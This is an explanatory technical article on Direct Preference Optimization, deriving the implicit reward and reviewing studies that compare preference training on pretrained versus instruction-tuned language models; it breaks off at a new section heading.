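# Implicit reward modelling in pretrained language models, and why the choice of preference-training method matters to them

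## What is an implicit reward, and how does preference training use it?

Preference training teaches a language model from comparisons. People, or other models, read two responses to the same prompt and mark one as better, and training then shifts the model towards responses of the better kind. Older methods use a separate reward model to score the quality of each response. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) describes a method, DPO, that works without a separate reward model. DPO gives a response a higher score the more training has raised its probability compared with a frozen copy of the model, and this score is called the implicit reward.

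*A Deep Dive into the Trade-Offs of Parameter-Efficient Preference Alignment Techniques* (2024) found that DPO worked well on models that already followed instructions but could damage models that had only learned to predict text. The study's explanation was that the second kind of model makes a poor reward model. Judging that explanation requires knowing what an implicit reward is, and in particular what it is when training begins.

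### From text prediction to preference pairs

A language model starts with pretraining, in which it learns to predict the next token (a word or a piece of one) across a very large body of text. The result is a pretrained model, or base model. It assigns a probability to every possible response $y$ to a prompt $x$, by multiplying together the probabilities of the response's tokens. Researchers work with the logarithm, which turns the product into a sum:

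$$\log \pi(y \mid x) = \sum_{k} \log \pi(y_k \mid x, y_{<k})$$

Here $\pi$ stands for the model, and $y_{<k}$ for the tokens before the $k$-th. These sums are negative and often large in magnitude. For example, a 40-token response whose tokens each have a probability of about 37% has a log-probability of about −40.

A pretrained model continues text, and an answer to a question is only one possible continuation. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) gives an example. Given the words "The president of the united states in 2006 was", the pretrained model Llama 3.1 405B Base produces the right name, then continues with the governor of Florida, a law on internet gambling and some facts about the calendar. Tülu 3 405B, which has had further training, gives the name and the dates of the president's two terms, then stops.

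Part of that further training is supervised fine-tuning (SFT), which is more next-token prediction, but on example responses to prompts. SFT teaches the format of question and answer, but its examples only show the model what to imitate. Preference pairs also show it what to avoid. Each pair consists of a prompt $x$, a chosen response $y_w$ and a rejected response $y_l$ (the subscripts stand for "win" and "lose"). Training on pairs works on whole responses, while SFT works token by token. According to Lambert, preference training currently comes after SFT and often before a further stage of reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers.

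The marks on preference pairs are noisy, because people disagree. The screened labellers whom OpenAI hired to train its InstructGPT models agreed with one another on 72.6% of comparisons, as Ouyang, Wu and colleagues reported in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022). A model of preferences therefore has to deal in probabilities. The usual choice is the Bradley–Terry model, a statistical model of paired comparisons from 1952. It supposes that each response has a hidden score $r(x,y)$, and that the probability of a person preferring $y_1$ to $y_2$ is

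$$p(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2)\big)$$

where $\sigma(t) = 1/(1+e^{-t})$ is the logistic function. Equal scores give a probability of 50%, a lead of 1 gives 73%, and a lead of 2 gives 88%. Only the difference between the scores enters the formula. Adding the same amount to the score of every response to a prompt changes no prediction, and the derivation of DPO turns on this fact.

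### The explicit reward model and the KL penalty

The older route, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), first fits the hidden scores and then trains the language model to earn high ones. To build the scorer, Ouyang and colleagues took a language model that had been through SFT, removed the last layer, which converts the network's internal state into next-token scores, and trained it to output a single number in place of a next-token distribution. *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020) describes the added part as a linear layer with random starting values. The result is an explicit reward model. Training minimises the Bradley–Terry loss,

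$$\mathcal{L}(r) = -\,\mathbb{E}\,\log \sigma\big(r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l)\big)$$

averaged over the preference pairs (the symbol $\mathbb{E}$ denotes an average). The loss is small when the model scores the chosen response well above the rejected one.

For InstructGPT, labellers ranked between four and nine responses to each of about 33,000 prompts, and a ranking of nine responses yields 36 pairs. Reward models trained on such rankings predicted the choices of the labellers who had supplied them 72.4% of the time, and the choices of other labellers 69.6% of the time. Both figures are close to the rate at which the labellers agreed with one another. Adding the same constant to every score does not change the loss, so the zero point of the reward was arbitrary. Ouyang and colleagues set it so that the labellers' own demonstrations scored 0 on average.

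Next comes reinforcement learning. The language model, which in this setting goes by the name of policy, writes responses, the reward model scores them, and an algorithm such as proximal policy optimisation (PPO) makes high-scoring responses more probable. The objective has two terms:

$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}_{x,\; y \sim \pi}\big(r(x,y)\big) \;-\; \beta\, \mathrm{KL}\big(\pi(\cdot \mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(\cdot \mid x)\big)$$

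The second term is a penalty for moving away from a reference model $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$, a frozen model that is usually the one training started from. The penalty is $\beta$ times the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is the average of $\log\,(\pi/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})$ over responses sampled from the policy. The divergence is zero when the two models are identical, and it grows as the policy puts more probability on responses that are unlikely under the reference model.

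The penalty is there because a policy trained only to maximise the learned score may exploit the reward model's errors, as the textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) explains. *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019), an early application of the method to language, used the penalty to keep the policy within the range of text on which the reward model was valid. In that study's style experiments, the human raters judged only style, and the penalty also kept the text coherent and on topic. The penalty also discourages the policy from producing only one kind of response.

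RLHF works, but it is cumbersome. The policy has to generate text throughout training, and because text consists of discrete tokens, one cannot simply differentiate the reward with respect to the policy's parameters. According to *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (Xiao, Wang et al., 2024), the standard pipeline holds four models in memory at once, while DPO holds two.

### Deriving DPO

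DPO starts from the same objective. Rafailov and colleagues observed that its known exact solution can be rearranged to express the reward in terms of the optimal policy.

The KL term is itself an average over responses from the policy, so both terms fit under one average. Dividing by $-\beta$ turns the maximisation into a minimisation of

$$\mathbb{E}_{x,\; y \sim \pi}\left(\log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)} - \frac{1}{\beta}\, r(x,y)\right)$$

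Now define a new distribution, which takes the reference model's probabilities and multiplies each by a factor that grows with the reward:

$$\pi^*(y \mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)\, \exp\!\left(\frac{r(x,y)}{\beta}\right), \qquad Z(x) = \sum_{y} \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)\, \exp\!\left(\frac{r(x,y)}{\beta}\right)$$

The number $Z(x)$ makes the probabilities add up to one. For each prompt, the quantity to be minimised is then $\mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi^*) - \log Z(x)$. The policy does not affect $Z(x)$, and a KL divergence reaches its minimum of zero only when the two distributions are identical, so the best policy is $\pi^*$.

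For example, suppose a prompt has only two possible responses, with rewards of 0 and 1, and the reference model gives them probabilities of 80% and 20%. With $\beta = 1$, the best policy gives them 59.5% and 40.5%, so the better response's probability roughly doubles, and the penalty keeps it from rising further. With $\beta = 0.1$, the penalty is so weak that the better response gets 99.98%.

For real text the formula is no use as it stands, because $Z(x)$ is a sum over every possible response. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens there are about $10^{94}$ responses of 20 tokens. The way round the obstacle is to take logarithms and solve for the reward:

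$$r(x,y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi^*(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)} + \beta \log Z(x)$$

This equation expresses the reward in terms of its optimal policy. The awkward sum remains, but it depends only on the prompt, so it is the same for both responses in a pair. Bradley–Terry uses only the difference between the two rewards, so the term cancels. In the toy case with $\beta = 1$, the first part of the right-hand side is −0.295 for one response and 0.705 for the other. Both are 0.295 below the true rewards, so the difference between them is still exactly 1.

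What is left is a formula for the probability of a human preference that mentions only the policy and the reference. Rafailov and colleagues put the trainable model $\pi_\theta$ (where $\theta$ stands for its parameters) in the place of the ideal policy, and fit it to the preference pairs with the same loss that an explicit reward model uses:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{DPO}} = -\,\mathbb{E}\,\log \sigma\big(\hat r_\theta(x,y_w) - \hat r_\theta(x,y_l)\big)$$

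Here $\hat r_\theta$ is the implicit reward of a response, which takes the place of the explicit model's score:

$$\hat r_\theta(x,y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)}$$

Implicit and explicit reward models can use the same language model, preference pairs and loss, and differ only in how they compute the reward, as Razin, Lin and colleagues point out in *Why Is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?* (2025). Even so, implicit reward models often rank unseen responses less accurately.

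Rafailov and colleagues prove that writing the reward in this form does not restrict which preferences DPO can learn. Two reward functions that differ only by an amount that depends on the prompt predict the same preferences and have the same best policy, so they can be treated as the same reward. Every such family of rewards contains exactly one member of the form $\beta \log(\pi/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})$, provided that the reference gives every response a probability above zero. The paper's subtitle, "Your Language Model is Secretly a Reward Model", refers to this result but is easy to over-read. The theorem establishes that for any reward there is some model that encodes it, but not that a particular model encodes a good one or that training on a finite set of pairs will find the right one.

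The loss also uses only the direction of each preference and ignores its strength, as *Uncertainty-Normalized Margins for Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) notes. A pair on which the labeller barely had a preference therefore counts as much as a pair with one excellent and one dreadful response.

### What a training step does

Training follows the gradient of the loss, the direction in which a small change of the parameters raises it fastest, and moves the opposite way. For DPO the gradient is

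$$\nabla_\theta \mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{DPO}} = -\beta\, \mathbb{E}\Big(\sigma\big(\hat r_\theta(x,y_l) - \hat r_\theta(x,y_w)\big)\,\big(\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_w \mid x) - \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_l \mid x)\big)\Big)$$

The second bracket gives the direction of the update, which pushes the chosen response up and the rejected response down. The factor in front of it, $\sigma(\hat r_l - \hat r_w)$, is a weight between 0 and 1 that sets how hard a given pair pushes. When the implicit reward puts the rejected response ahead by 2, the weight is 0.88. When it puts the chosen response ahead by 2, the weight is 0.12, and the pair has little further effect. (The paper's appendix prints the two responses the other way round inside the weight; the version in the main text, given here, is the correct one.)

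The model acts as its own reward model during training through this weight, because its implicit reward determines which pairs training still emphasizes. The weight seems to matter in practice, since Rafailov and colleagues report that a version of the method without it can make the language model degenerate.

This example uses $\beta = 0.1$, the default of Rafailov and colleagues, and assumes that some training has changed the log-probabilities for a single pair as follows.

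| Response | Log-probability before | Log-probability after | Change | Implicit reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chosen | −40 | −38 | +2 | 0.2 |
| Rejected | −45 | −48 | −3 | −0.3 |

Before training, both implicit rewards were 0, the predicted probability that a person prefers the chosen response was 50%, and the loss was $\log 2$, or 0.693. Afterwards, the gap between the rewards is 0.5, the predicted probability is 62%, and the loss is 0.474. The weight on the pair has dropped from 0.50 to 0.38.

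The gain is modest, although the chosen response is now about seven times as probable as it was and the rejected response about twenty times less probable. This is because a small $\beta$ shrinks every log-ratio before it reaches the loss. To predict the preference in this pair with 90% confidence at $\beta = 0.1$, the model would have to shift the odds between the two responses by a factor of about 3.5 billion relative to the reference. At $\beta = 0.5$, the value that Rafailov and colleagues used for summarisation, the factor would be 81. The larger shift is less extreme than it looks because it is spread over all the tokens of both responses, but it shows why a low $\beta$ allows the model to move far from its starting point.

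### Every implicit reward starts at zero

The "before" column of the table shows why it is hard to call a pretrained model a good or bad reward model. The reference in DPO is a frozen copy of the model that training starts from. *ξ-DPO* (2026) describes the trained model and the reference as typically identical at the outset, and Razin and colleagues call this choice of reference canonical. So before the first step $\pi_\theta = \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$, and for every response to every prompt, the ratio between them is 1 and its logarithm is 0.

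The standard measure of a reward model is its preference accuracy, the share of pairs in which it scores the chosen response above the rejected one. Before preference training, a model's implicit reward is zero for every response, so every pair is a tie. Razin and colleagues count a tie as half a success, so any such model scores exactly 50%, whatever its size and whether or not it has had instruction tuning. In the worked pair, the model already gave the chosen response about 150 times the probability of the rejected one. The reference gave it the same advantage, so the subtraction cancels it.

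The same holds for the gradient. At the first step, the update gives every pair a weight of one half, whether or not the model already ranked it correctly. From then on, the implicit reward measures only what training has changed, not what the model could do beforehand.

An instruction-tuned model has a non-trivial implicit reward when measured against the pretrained model it came from, but DPO does not use that reward. When DPO starts from an instruction-tuned model, that model becomes the reference, which makes its implicit reward zero at the start of training. A pretrained model also starts DPO with an implicit reward of zero, so a difference between the two models' results after DPO cannot come from a difference in their initial implicit rewards.

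Rafailov and colleagues use the SFT model as the reference wherever one exists, and did not recommend starting from a bare pretrained model. No SFT model existed for their dialogue experiment, so they first gave Pythia-2.8B, a pretrained model, SFT on the chosen responses in the preference data. They explained that the reference should resemble the model that wrote the responses.

### What a good judge could mean before training

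If some untrained models really are better judges than others, their judgments must come from something other than the implicit reward. The nearest candidate is likelihood ranking, which orders responses by $\log \pi(y \mid x)$, with no reference model. In the worked pair, it ranks the chosen response higher before training, with a log-probability of −40 against −45 for the rejected one. Likelihood ranking is easy to confuse with the implicit reward because their formulas look similar. *Reward Auditor* (2025), for example, sets $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ to 1 for a DPO-trained model whose reference is unavailable, so the score depends only on the model's own probability. This is a sensible workaround, but it doesn't measure the implicit reward. Suppose that training raises a chosen response's log-probability from −40 to −38 and lowers a rejected one's from −35 to −37. The implicit reward is now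 higher for the chosen response, at 0.2 against −0.2, but the model is still nearly three times as likely to write the rejected one.

Likelihood also may not track quality in a pretrained model. The model's probabilities describe what text tends to follow a prompt, and Llama's ramble about governors and calendars was a plausible continuation by that standard. Longer responses also tend to have lower probabilities regardless of quality, because each additional token multiplies the probability by a number below one.

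In prompted judgement, we ask a language model to evaluate responses. We can show it a prompt and a response, ask whether the response is good, and use the probability of the token "Yes" as the score, or we can show it two responses and ask which is better. Razin and colleagues discuss a trained version of this method as a newer type of explicit reward model. Poor results from a pretrained model are hard to interpret, because the model may be unable to judge the responses, or it may treat the question as text to continue rather than something to answer.

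A model may also contain the relevant information without expressing it in either of these ways. When a network reads a prompt and a response, it produces an internal representation of the text, which is a long list of numbers. An explicit reward model applies a linear layer to this list. A researcher can freeze the network, train only the linear layer on preference pairs, and test how well it ranks new pairs. High accuracy would mean that the representation already separated better responses from worse ones. Because the linear layer is trained on preference data, the test shows what a researcher can extract from the model, not whether the model makes the judgement unaided.

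Of these three, the representations are most directly connected to DPO. Training on one pair also changes the probabilities of responses in other pairs, and which ones change depends partly on what the network represents as similar. A starting model with good representations might therefore learn a good implicit reward faster, although that reward starts at zero for any model. This argument shows only that the effect is plausible, and Razin and colleagues weaken it somewhat by finding that an implicit reward depends more on the exact tokens of a response than an explicit reward does.

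*A Deep Dive into the Trade-Offs* uses the idea of a reward model in more than one of these senses. It suggests that the harm came from the base model's inability to "effectively represent the reward", which reads most naturally as a claim about internal representations. It also describes pretrained models as "not strong inherent reward models", which could refer to likelihood ranking or to prompted judgement. Elsewhere it attributes the outcome of DPO to the starting model "as it also acts like a reward model". That describes the implicit reward, which starts out equal for pretrained and instruction-tuned models. The paper explicitly presents the first claim as a hypothesis, and it gives no more evidence for the other two. The study scored its models on benchmarks of knowledge, reasoning, instruction following and toxicity, but did not measure how well any of them ranked preference pairs.

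## What happens when pretrained and instruction-tuned models get the same preference training?

A fair test of the claim about pretrained models requires pairs of models that differ only in their instruction tuning. *A Deep Dive into the Trade-Offs of Parameter-Efficient Preference Alignment Techniques* uses two such pairs of seven-billion-parameter models. It compares the pretrained LLaMA-1 with the instruction-tuned Vicuna-v1.3, and the pretrained Mistral-7b with the instruction-tuned Mistral-7b-Instruct. All four date from 2023 and are several generations old, so the results may not hold for newer models.

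### The 2024 experiment

The researchers trained each model with SFT in some runs and DPO in others. They used two public datasets, HH-RLHF and BeaverTails, each split into a helpful part and a harmless part. Many of the harmless responses in HH-RLHF decline to answer, while those in BeaverTails tend to be informative. BeaverTails doesn't come with this split, so the researchers made it from the dataset's labels. For the helpful part, they chose the response labelled "better" in each pair, even if it was unsafe. For the harmless part, they took pairs with one safe and one unsafe response and chose the safe one.

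Every run lasted 700 steps of 16 examples, about 11,200 in total, and the researchers used five random seeds. Their tables give one figure per setting with no measure of spread, so small differences are hard to interpret. To fit the work on a single graphics card, they froze the models' weights and trained small matrices added to them, a technique called LoRA (low-rank adaptation). A variant, QLoRA, saves more memory by storing weights at lower precision.

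Four of the study's benchmarks are relevant here. AlpacaEval gives a win rate against GPT-4 on 805 written instructions. MMLU tests knowledge in 57 subjects, and BIG-Bench Hard (BBH) consists of 23 difficult tasks on which only exact answers count. For RealToxicity, the models responded to 1,000 prompts likely to provoke toxic text, and a separate classifier scored the responses, with higher scores meaning less toxic text.

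After training with QLoRA on the helpful part of BeaverTails, the models scored as follows.

| Model | Type | AlpacaEval after SFT | AlpacaEval after DPO | RealToxicity after SFT | RealToxicity after DPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-1 | Pretrained | 3.98 | 2.86 | 1.91 | 2.10 |
| Vicuna-v1.3 | Instruction-tuned | 8.82 | 11.94 | 1.88 | 2.51 |
| Mistral-7b | Pretrained | 7.08 | 3.60 | 1.57 | −9.38 |
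| Mistral-7b-Instruct | Instruction-tuned | 8.10 | 15.30 | 1.15 | 2.17 |

After DPO, Mistral-7b-Instruct did nearly twice as well on AlpacaEval as it did after SFT, while the pretrained Mistral-7b did about half as well. On BeaverTails, across both parts of the dataset and both kinds of adapter, SFT beat DPO in all eight comparisons on pretrained models, and DPO beat SFT in all eight on instruction-tuned models. Even without error bars, a pattern this consistent is unlikely to be noise.

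The pattern is weaker on HH-RLHF. DPO still beat SFT on the instruction-tuned models, but on the helpful part of the dataset it also beat SFT on the pretrained ones, with AlpacaEval win rates of 3.10 against 2.37 for Mistral-7b and 2.22 against 0.37 for LLaMA-1. These win rates are all very low, but they don't fit the rule that pretrained models should get SFT and instruction-tuned models should get DPO.

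The AlpacaEval tables also include no scores from before training, so DPO may have improved Mistral-7b's answers, but by less than SFT did. The evidence of damage comes from the other benchmarks, on which the researchers also tested the original Mistral-7b. The next table shows its scores after DPO with QLoRA on each part of the data.

| Training data for DPO | BBH | MMLU | AlpacaEval | RealToxicity |
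|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (original Mistral-7b) | 0.395 | 0.590 | not given | 1.26 |
| HH-RLHF, harmless | 0.149 | 0.484 | 0.50 | 3.20 |
| HH-RLHF, helpful | 0.397 | 0.583 | 3.10 | 3.23 |
| BeaverTails, harmless | 0.402 | 0.590 | 3.98 | −3.70 |
| BeaverTails, helpful | 0.418 | 0.594 | 3.60 | −9.38 |

Three of the four runs did harm, but in different ways. Training on the harmless part of HH-RLHF made the BBH score much worse and improved the toxicity score. The researchers attributed this to overfitting on lower-quality data. Many of the chosen responses in that data are refusals, so the model may have learned to decline most requests, which would produce roughly these scores, but this is only a guess. Training on BeaverTails left knowledge and reasoning intact but made the toxicity score much worse.

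The unsafe responses among the chosen ones do not seem sufficient to explain Mistral-7b's collapse after DPO on the helpful part of BeaverTails. Mistral-7b-Instruct trained on the same pairs, and its toxicity score rose from 1.27 to 2.17. Mistral-7b's score also fell after training on the harmless part, where every chosen response is safe.

### Were the pretrained models poor reward models?

The researchers did not test their hypothesis that pretrained models make poor reward models, but one can still compare its predictions with the scores.

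Compared with SFT, DPO worked worse for Mistral-7b than for LLaMA-1, even though Mistral-7b is a much better pretrained model. This counts against the explanation that pretrained models fail under DPO because they cannot represent the reward, since a better model should then fail less badly. After SFT on the helpful part of BeaverTails, Mistral-7b scored 0.589 on MMLU and LLaMA-1 scored 0.355. Mistral-7b's toxicity score collapsed after DPO, while LLaMA-1's was slightly better than after SFT. LLaMA-1's advantage from DPO was larger with the harmless part, at 3.36 against 2.01. Mistral-7b also fell further behind its SFT version on AlpacaEval than LLaMA-1 did.

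The researchers are also inconsistent about which rewards a pretrained model cannot represent. They first suggest that it has more difficulty with objective preferences such as harmlessness than with broad ones such as helpfulness. This fits poorly with the toxicity scores, which worsened more with the helpful data than with the harmless data. Later they say that the model cannot provide rewards for broader preferences, but on HH-RLHF, DPO on helpful data did better than SFT.

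The choice of adapter also affected the results in a way the hypothesis does not explain. With LoRA, DPO on the harmless part of BeaverTails left Mistral-7b with a toxicity score of 0.64, still a decline but a much smaller one than the drop to −3.70 with QLoRA. Storing weights more precisely should not much improve a model's judgement of responses, so unstable training may have caused part of the QLoRA collapse. The collapse on the helpful part was the same with either adapter.

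The comparison between SFT and DPO may not be fair, because their training settings differed. The SFT runs used a learning rate of $2 \times 10^{-4}$ and applied LoRA to only two kinds of weight matrix, both in the attention layers. The DPO runs used a learning rate of $5 \times 10^{-5}$ and applied LoRA to seven kinds of matrix throughout the network. The rank, which sets the size of the matrices LoRA adds, was 64 for SFT and 16 for DPO. LoRA normally multiplies its correction by the ratio of a setting called alpha to the rank, which was 0.25 for SFT and 2 for DPO. The published settings do not include $\beta$.

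The researchers chose these settings by a search on validation data. This is reasonable practice, but it means the comparison between SFT and DPO does not isolate the effect of the loss function, because other settings differ too. The settings alone cannot explain why instruction-tuned models did well, because those models trained with the same settings. The settings could be part of the explanation if pretrained models are more sensitive to a high learning rate or a large correction.

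A simpler explanation accounts for much of the AlpacaEval pattern. SFT teaches a pretrained model to answer an instruction and then stop. An instruction-tuned model already does this, so more SFT on a different dataset adds little and may overwrite something useful. In the study, SFT on the helpful part of BeaverTails lowered Mistral-7b-Instruct's MMLU score from 0.535 to 0.519, while DPO left it at 0.535. The training data also used the Vicuna and Mistral chat templates, which mark where a user's turn ends and the answer begins. Pretrained models have probably seen little of this markup, which instruction-tuned models have seen many times.

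This explanation does not account for the toxicity collapse. Explaining the collapse requires knowing how DPO can shift probability towards bad text, which a later section covers.

### Three meanings of "weak"

*A Deep Dive into the Trade-Offs* explains LLaMA-1's poor results under DPO by calling it a weaker base model, and calls instruction-tuned models strong. This conflates instruction tuning with the quality of pretraining. Neither LLaMA-1 nor Mistral-7b is instruction-tuned, but Mistral-7b is better pretrained, as their MMLU scores show. Yet DPO damaged Mistral-7b more than any other model in the study. If weakness means poor pretraining, this result is evidence against the idea that weakness causes the damage.

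In other work, a "weak" model is a small one. *FinTrace* (2026), which covers financial tasks that require a model to call software tools over many steps, reports that DPO after SFT made results slightly worse for Qwen3-8B but gave the largest improvements in final answers for Qwen3-32B. Both models had SFT on the task first, so they differ in size. The result cannot support a claim about models without instruction tuning, even if someone describes it as DPO failing on the weaker model.

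A short round of SFT can address a failure caused by a lack of instruction tuning, but not one caused by the model's small size or poor pretraining.

### The same pretrained model with and without SFT

Saeidi, Verma and Baral (2024), in *Insights into Alignment*, isolated the effect of instruction tuning better by applying the same preference training to three versions of Mistral-7B. The first was the pretrained model after SFT on UltraChat, a collection of chat conversations. The second was the pretrained model without SFT, and the third was Mistral's own instruction-tuned model. The preference data was UltraFeedback, which has about 63,000 pairs.

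They trained all the weights, without LoRA, using $\beta = 0.1$ and a peak learning rate of $5 \times 10^{-7}$. This learning rate is a hundredth of the one used for DPO in *A Deep Dive into the Trade-Offs*, but the two rates are not directly comparable because LoRA usually uses higher rates than full training.

DPO without SFT did poorly on MT-Bench, a conversation test that GPT-4 scores from 0 to 10, as the reward-model hypothesis predicts. Results on the other benchmarks were the opposite. On MT-Bench, KTO, another preference method, did about as well without SFT as the SFT model.

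| Training of Mistral-7B | GSM8K | MMLU | TruthfulQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| SFT only | 26.8 | 60.9 | 43.7 |
| SFT, then DPO | 30.6 | 59.9 | 44.8 |
| DPO only | 36.0 | 63.1 | 51.2 |

GSM8K consists of school mathematics problems, and TruthfulQA tests whether a model repeats common falsehoods. DPO alone gave the best score on both, and on MMLU. It also did better on seven reasoning tests, with an average of 70.6 against 68.3 for SFT followed by DPO. (The paper prints 65.64 for the second average, but the seven individual scores in its table average 68.3.)

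These results are hard to reconcile with the idea that DPO generally damages a model that hasn't been instruction-tuned, but they don't establish that DPO made Mistral-7B better at mathematics. The tables have no row for the model before any of this training, so the gap may exist because SFT on chat conversations reduced some ability that DPO alone preserved. DPO may have changed the model less because its learning rate was so low.

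The test formats help explain why DPO without SFT did well on GSM8K and MMLU but badly on MT-Bench, which tests conversation. For GSM8K and MMLU, Saeidi and colleagues put five worked examples in the prompt, and a pretrained model can continue such a pattern without any training in how to answer. MT-Bench requires a free-form answer to a user, so it is the benchmark that depends most on the habits that SFT teaches.

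Even when training started from the instruction-tuned model, DPO was not the better choice on every task. It scored about the same as SFT on MT-Bench, which tests conversation (7.51 against 7.47), and much higher on TruthfulQA (68.2 against 49.5), but it lowered GSM8K from 37.7 to 33.6.

### When DPO adds little to an instruction-tuned model

In *Weak-to-Strong Preference Optimization*, Zhu, He and colleagues (2024) report DPO results that seem to reverse the 2024 pattern completely. DPO helped every model except the best instruction-tuned one. They trained Qwen2 models with 1.5 and 7 billion parameters on UltraFeedback. The table gives each score before and after DPO. AlpacaEval 2 and Arena-Hard scores are win rates in per cent.

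| Model before DPO | AlpacaEval 2 | Arena-Hard | MT-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-1.5B with UltraChat SFT | 2.30 → 4.79 | 0.90 → 2.60 | 4.68 → 5.03 |
| Qwen2-1.5B-Instruct | 3.42 → 6.77 | 2.40 → 4.00 | 5.05 → 5.60 |
| Qwen2-7B with UltraChat SFT | 5.65 → 8.45 | 5.30 → 10.70 | 5.86 → 6.70 |
| Qwen2-7B-Instruct | 28.32 → 28.15 | 39.70 → 39.30 | 7.19 → 7.26 |

The decline for Qwen2-7B-Instruct is tiny, and its MT-Bench score rose. Its AlpacaEval 2 score, corrected for answer length, also rose from 30.73 to 32.10. It is more accurate to say that DPO had little effect on this model.

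The paper labels its first and third models "Base", but both had SFT on UltraChat before DPO, so it did not test DPO directly on pretrained models. This practice is common. The experiments in *Understanding Negative Learning in Large Language Model Fine-tuning* (2025) also gave all "base" models SFT on UltraChat before DPO. Much of the apparent evidence about DPO on base models is therefore evidence about SFT followed by DPO, the sequence that *A Deep Dive into the Trade-Offs* recommends, and it supports that recommendation. *Token-weighted Direct Preference Optimization with Attention* (2026) reports DPO on Mistral-7B after SFT on UltraChat, and all the scores in its table rose substantially, one of them from 8.77 to 18.56.

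Zhu and colleagues suggest that DPO added so little to Qwen2-7B-Instruct because the model had already been through extensive preference training, perhaps on some of the same data. The model still had room to improve, since their own method raised its Arena-Hard score from 39.70 to 49.60. That method trains a large model to reproduce the changes in probability that preference training made in a small one, in effect using the small model's implicit reward to train the large model. The same preference data was available in both cases, so DPO was limited by how it used that data with this model.

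One of Zhu and colleagues' smaller experiments is directly relevant to the reward-model hypothesis. They trained a pretrained Qwen2 model, without SFT, on an external reward, the log-ratio between Qwen2-1.5B-Instruct and its pretrained version. If pretrained models failed only because they supply a poor reward, the external reward should have helped a great deal, but the Arena-Hard score rose only from 7.70 to 9.30. They take this modest gain as a sign of how much SFT contributes. However, the external reward may itself have been poor, so the experiment doesn't fully isolate the effect of SFT. Their method did work well on a pretrained model without SFT in a much simpler task, writing summaries of a set length.

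### Direct tests on newer pretrained models

The most extensive test of DPO on bare pretrained models is by Raghavendra, Kang and Ritter (2025), in *Balancing the Budget*. They used six models from the Llama 3 and Qwen2.5 families, ranging from 1 to 8 billion parameters, and between 100 and 20,000 training examples. The tasks were summarisation, helpfulness, instruction following and school mathematics. They divided a fixed number of examples between SFT and preference training in different proportions, from all SFT to all preference training.

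Preference training alone gave little or no improvement on the smaller models. On the larger ones, it improved summarisation and instruction following once there was enough data, but mathematics improved only modestly. SFT on the same models steadily improved every task. This agrees with the 2024 finding that SFT suits pretrained models better, although preference training failed less severely here than on Mistral-7b, which collapsed. Raghavendra and colleagues describe a "cold start problem", in which preference training has trouble getting started.

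Using less than 10% of the examples for SFT and the rest for preference training was enough to fix this problem, improving results on mathematics benchmarks such as GSM8K by 15 to 20%. A reading of 50 of the Llama 3.1 8B model's answers to GSM8K problems showed what the SFT had changed. The pretrained model often replied with a single word or phrase, even when the prompt told it to reason step by step in a set format. Preference training alone, on 10,000 examples, produced some step-by-step reasoning but did not teach the format. When a tenth of the examples were used for SFT instead, the model learned the format and solved many more problems.

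Their explanation is the distance between the desired answers and what the reference model would write. DPO penalises movement away from the reference model, so a pretrained model that rarely reasons in steps is a poor starting point. They tested this by lowering $\beta$, which weakens the penalty, and mathematics improved slightly. The improvement is small, but it counts somewhat against the reward-model hypothesis. If the reward that a pretrained model learns during DPO were misleading, letting the model follow it further should make the answers worse.

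Reinforcement learning has similar problems with pretrained models, even when the reward does not come from the language model and a poor implicit reward therefore cannot be the cause. In *PEARL* (2026), models translate written problems into mathematical optimisation problems, and solver software takes part in the training. When reinforcement learning was applied directly to Qwen3-8B-Base, a pretrained model, training was unstable and performance was poor. The researchers concluded that such models need SFT first to learn basic format-following.

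Newer instruction-tuned models also show the other half of the 2024 pattern, that SFT can hurt them. In *How2Everything* (2026), SFT on step-by-step instructions for everyday goals changed the scores of the pretrained Qwen3 and OLMo-3 models by between −0.3 and +1.2 points. It lowered the scores of all three instruction-tuned models, with OLMo-3-7B falling from 30.23 to 22.07. *Olmo 3* (2025) provides a closer comparison of SFT and DPO, because both used the same chosen responses. More SFT on these responses lowered every score of a model that had already had SFT. DPO paired them with rejected responses from a much smaller model, and brought strong gains in mathematics and code.

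Hiss, Dekoninck and Vechev (2026), in *Learning from Saturated Data*, report a clear counterexample to the claim that DPO fails on pretrained models. They trained Qwen3-1.7B-Base on 2,302 GSM8K questions for which all eight of its sampled answers were correct. For each question, a larger model, Qwen3-30B, compared the eight answers, and the best and worst became a preference pair. DPO raised accuracy on the test questions from 67.8% to 75.5%, while SFT reached only 68.1%. The instruction-tuned version barely improved under DPO, from 84.3% to 84.4%. On GSM8K, then, only the pretrained model benefited from DPO, the reverse of what happened with Mistral in 2024.

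The conditions were favourable because the pretrained model could already solve two thirds of the problems, so it had little trouble with format, and the responses in the pairs were its own. Hiss and colleagues also kept whichever checkpoint did best on validation questions, which would hide any damage late in training. On a second task, long sums, SFT did better than DPO, although DPO still improved on the model it started from.

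The same experiment also shows that a pretrained model can learn through DPO from answers it judges poorly when prompted. When Hiss and colleagues asked Qwen3-1.7B-Base to compare the GSM8K answers, its rankings had a slightly negative correlation (−0.2) with those of the larger model. DPO worked because the labels came from a better judge. Even with the model's own labels, DPO raised accuracy to 69.3%, and with random labels accuracy stayed at 67.7%. But when a preference method without a reference model used the model's own labels, accuracy fell to 55.4%, so bad judgements can reduce accuracy when they determine which response counts as better. In the 2024 study, those labels came with the datasets, not from the pretrained models.

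## How well does a pretrained model judge preferences before any preference training?

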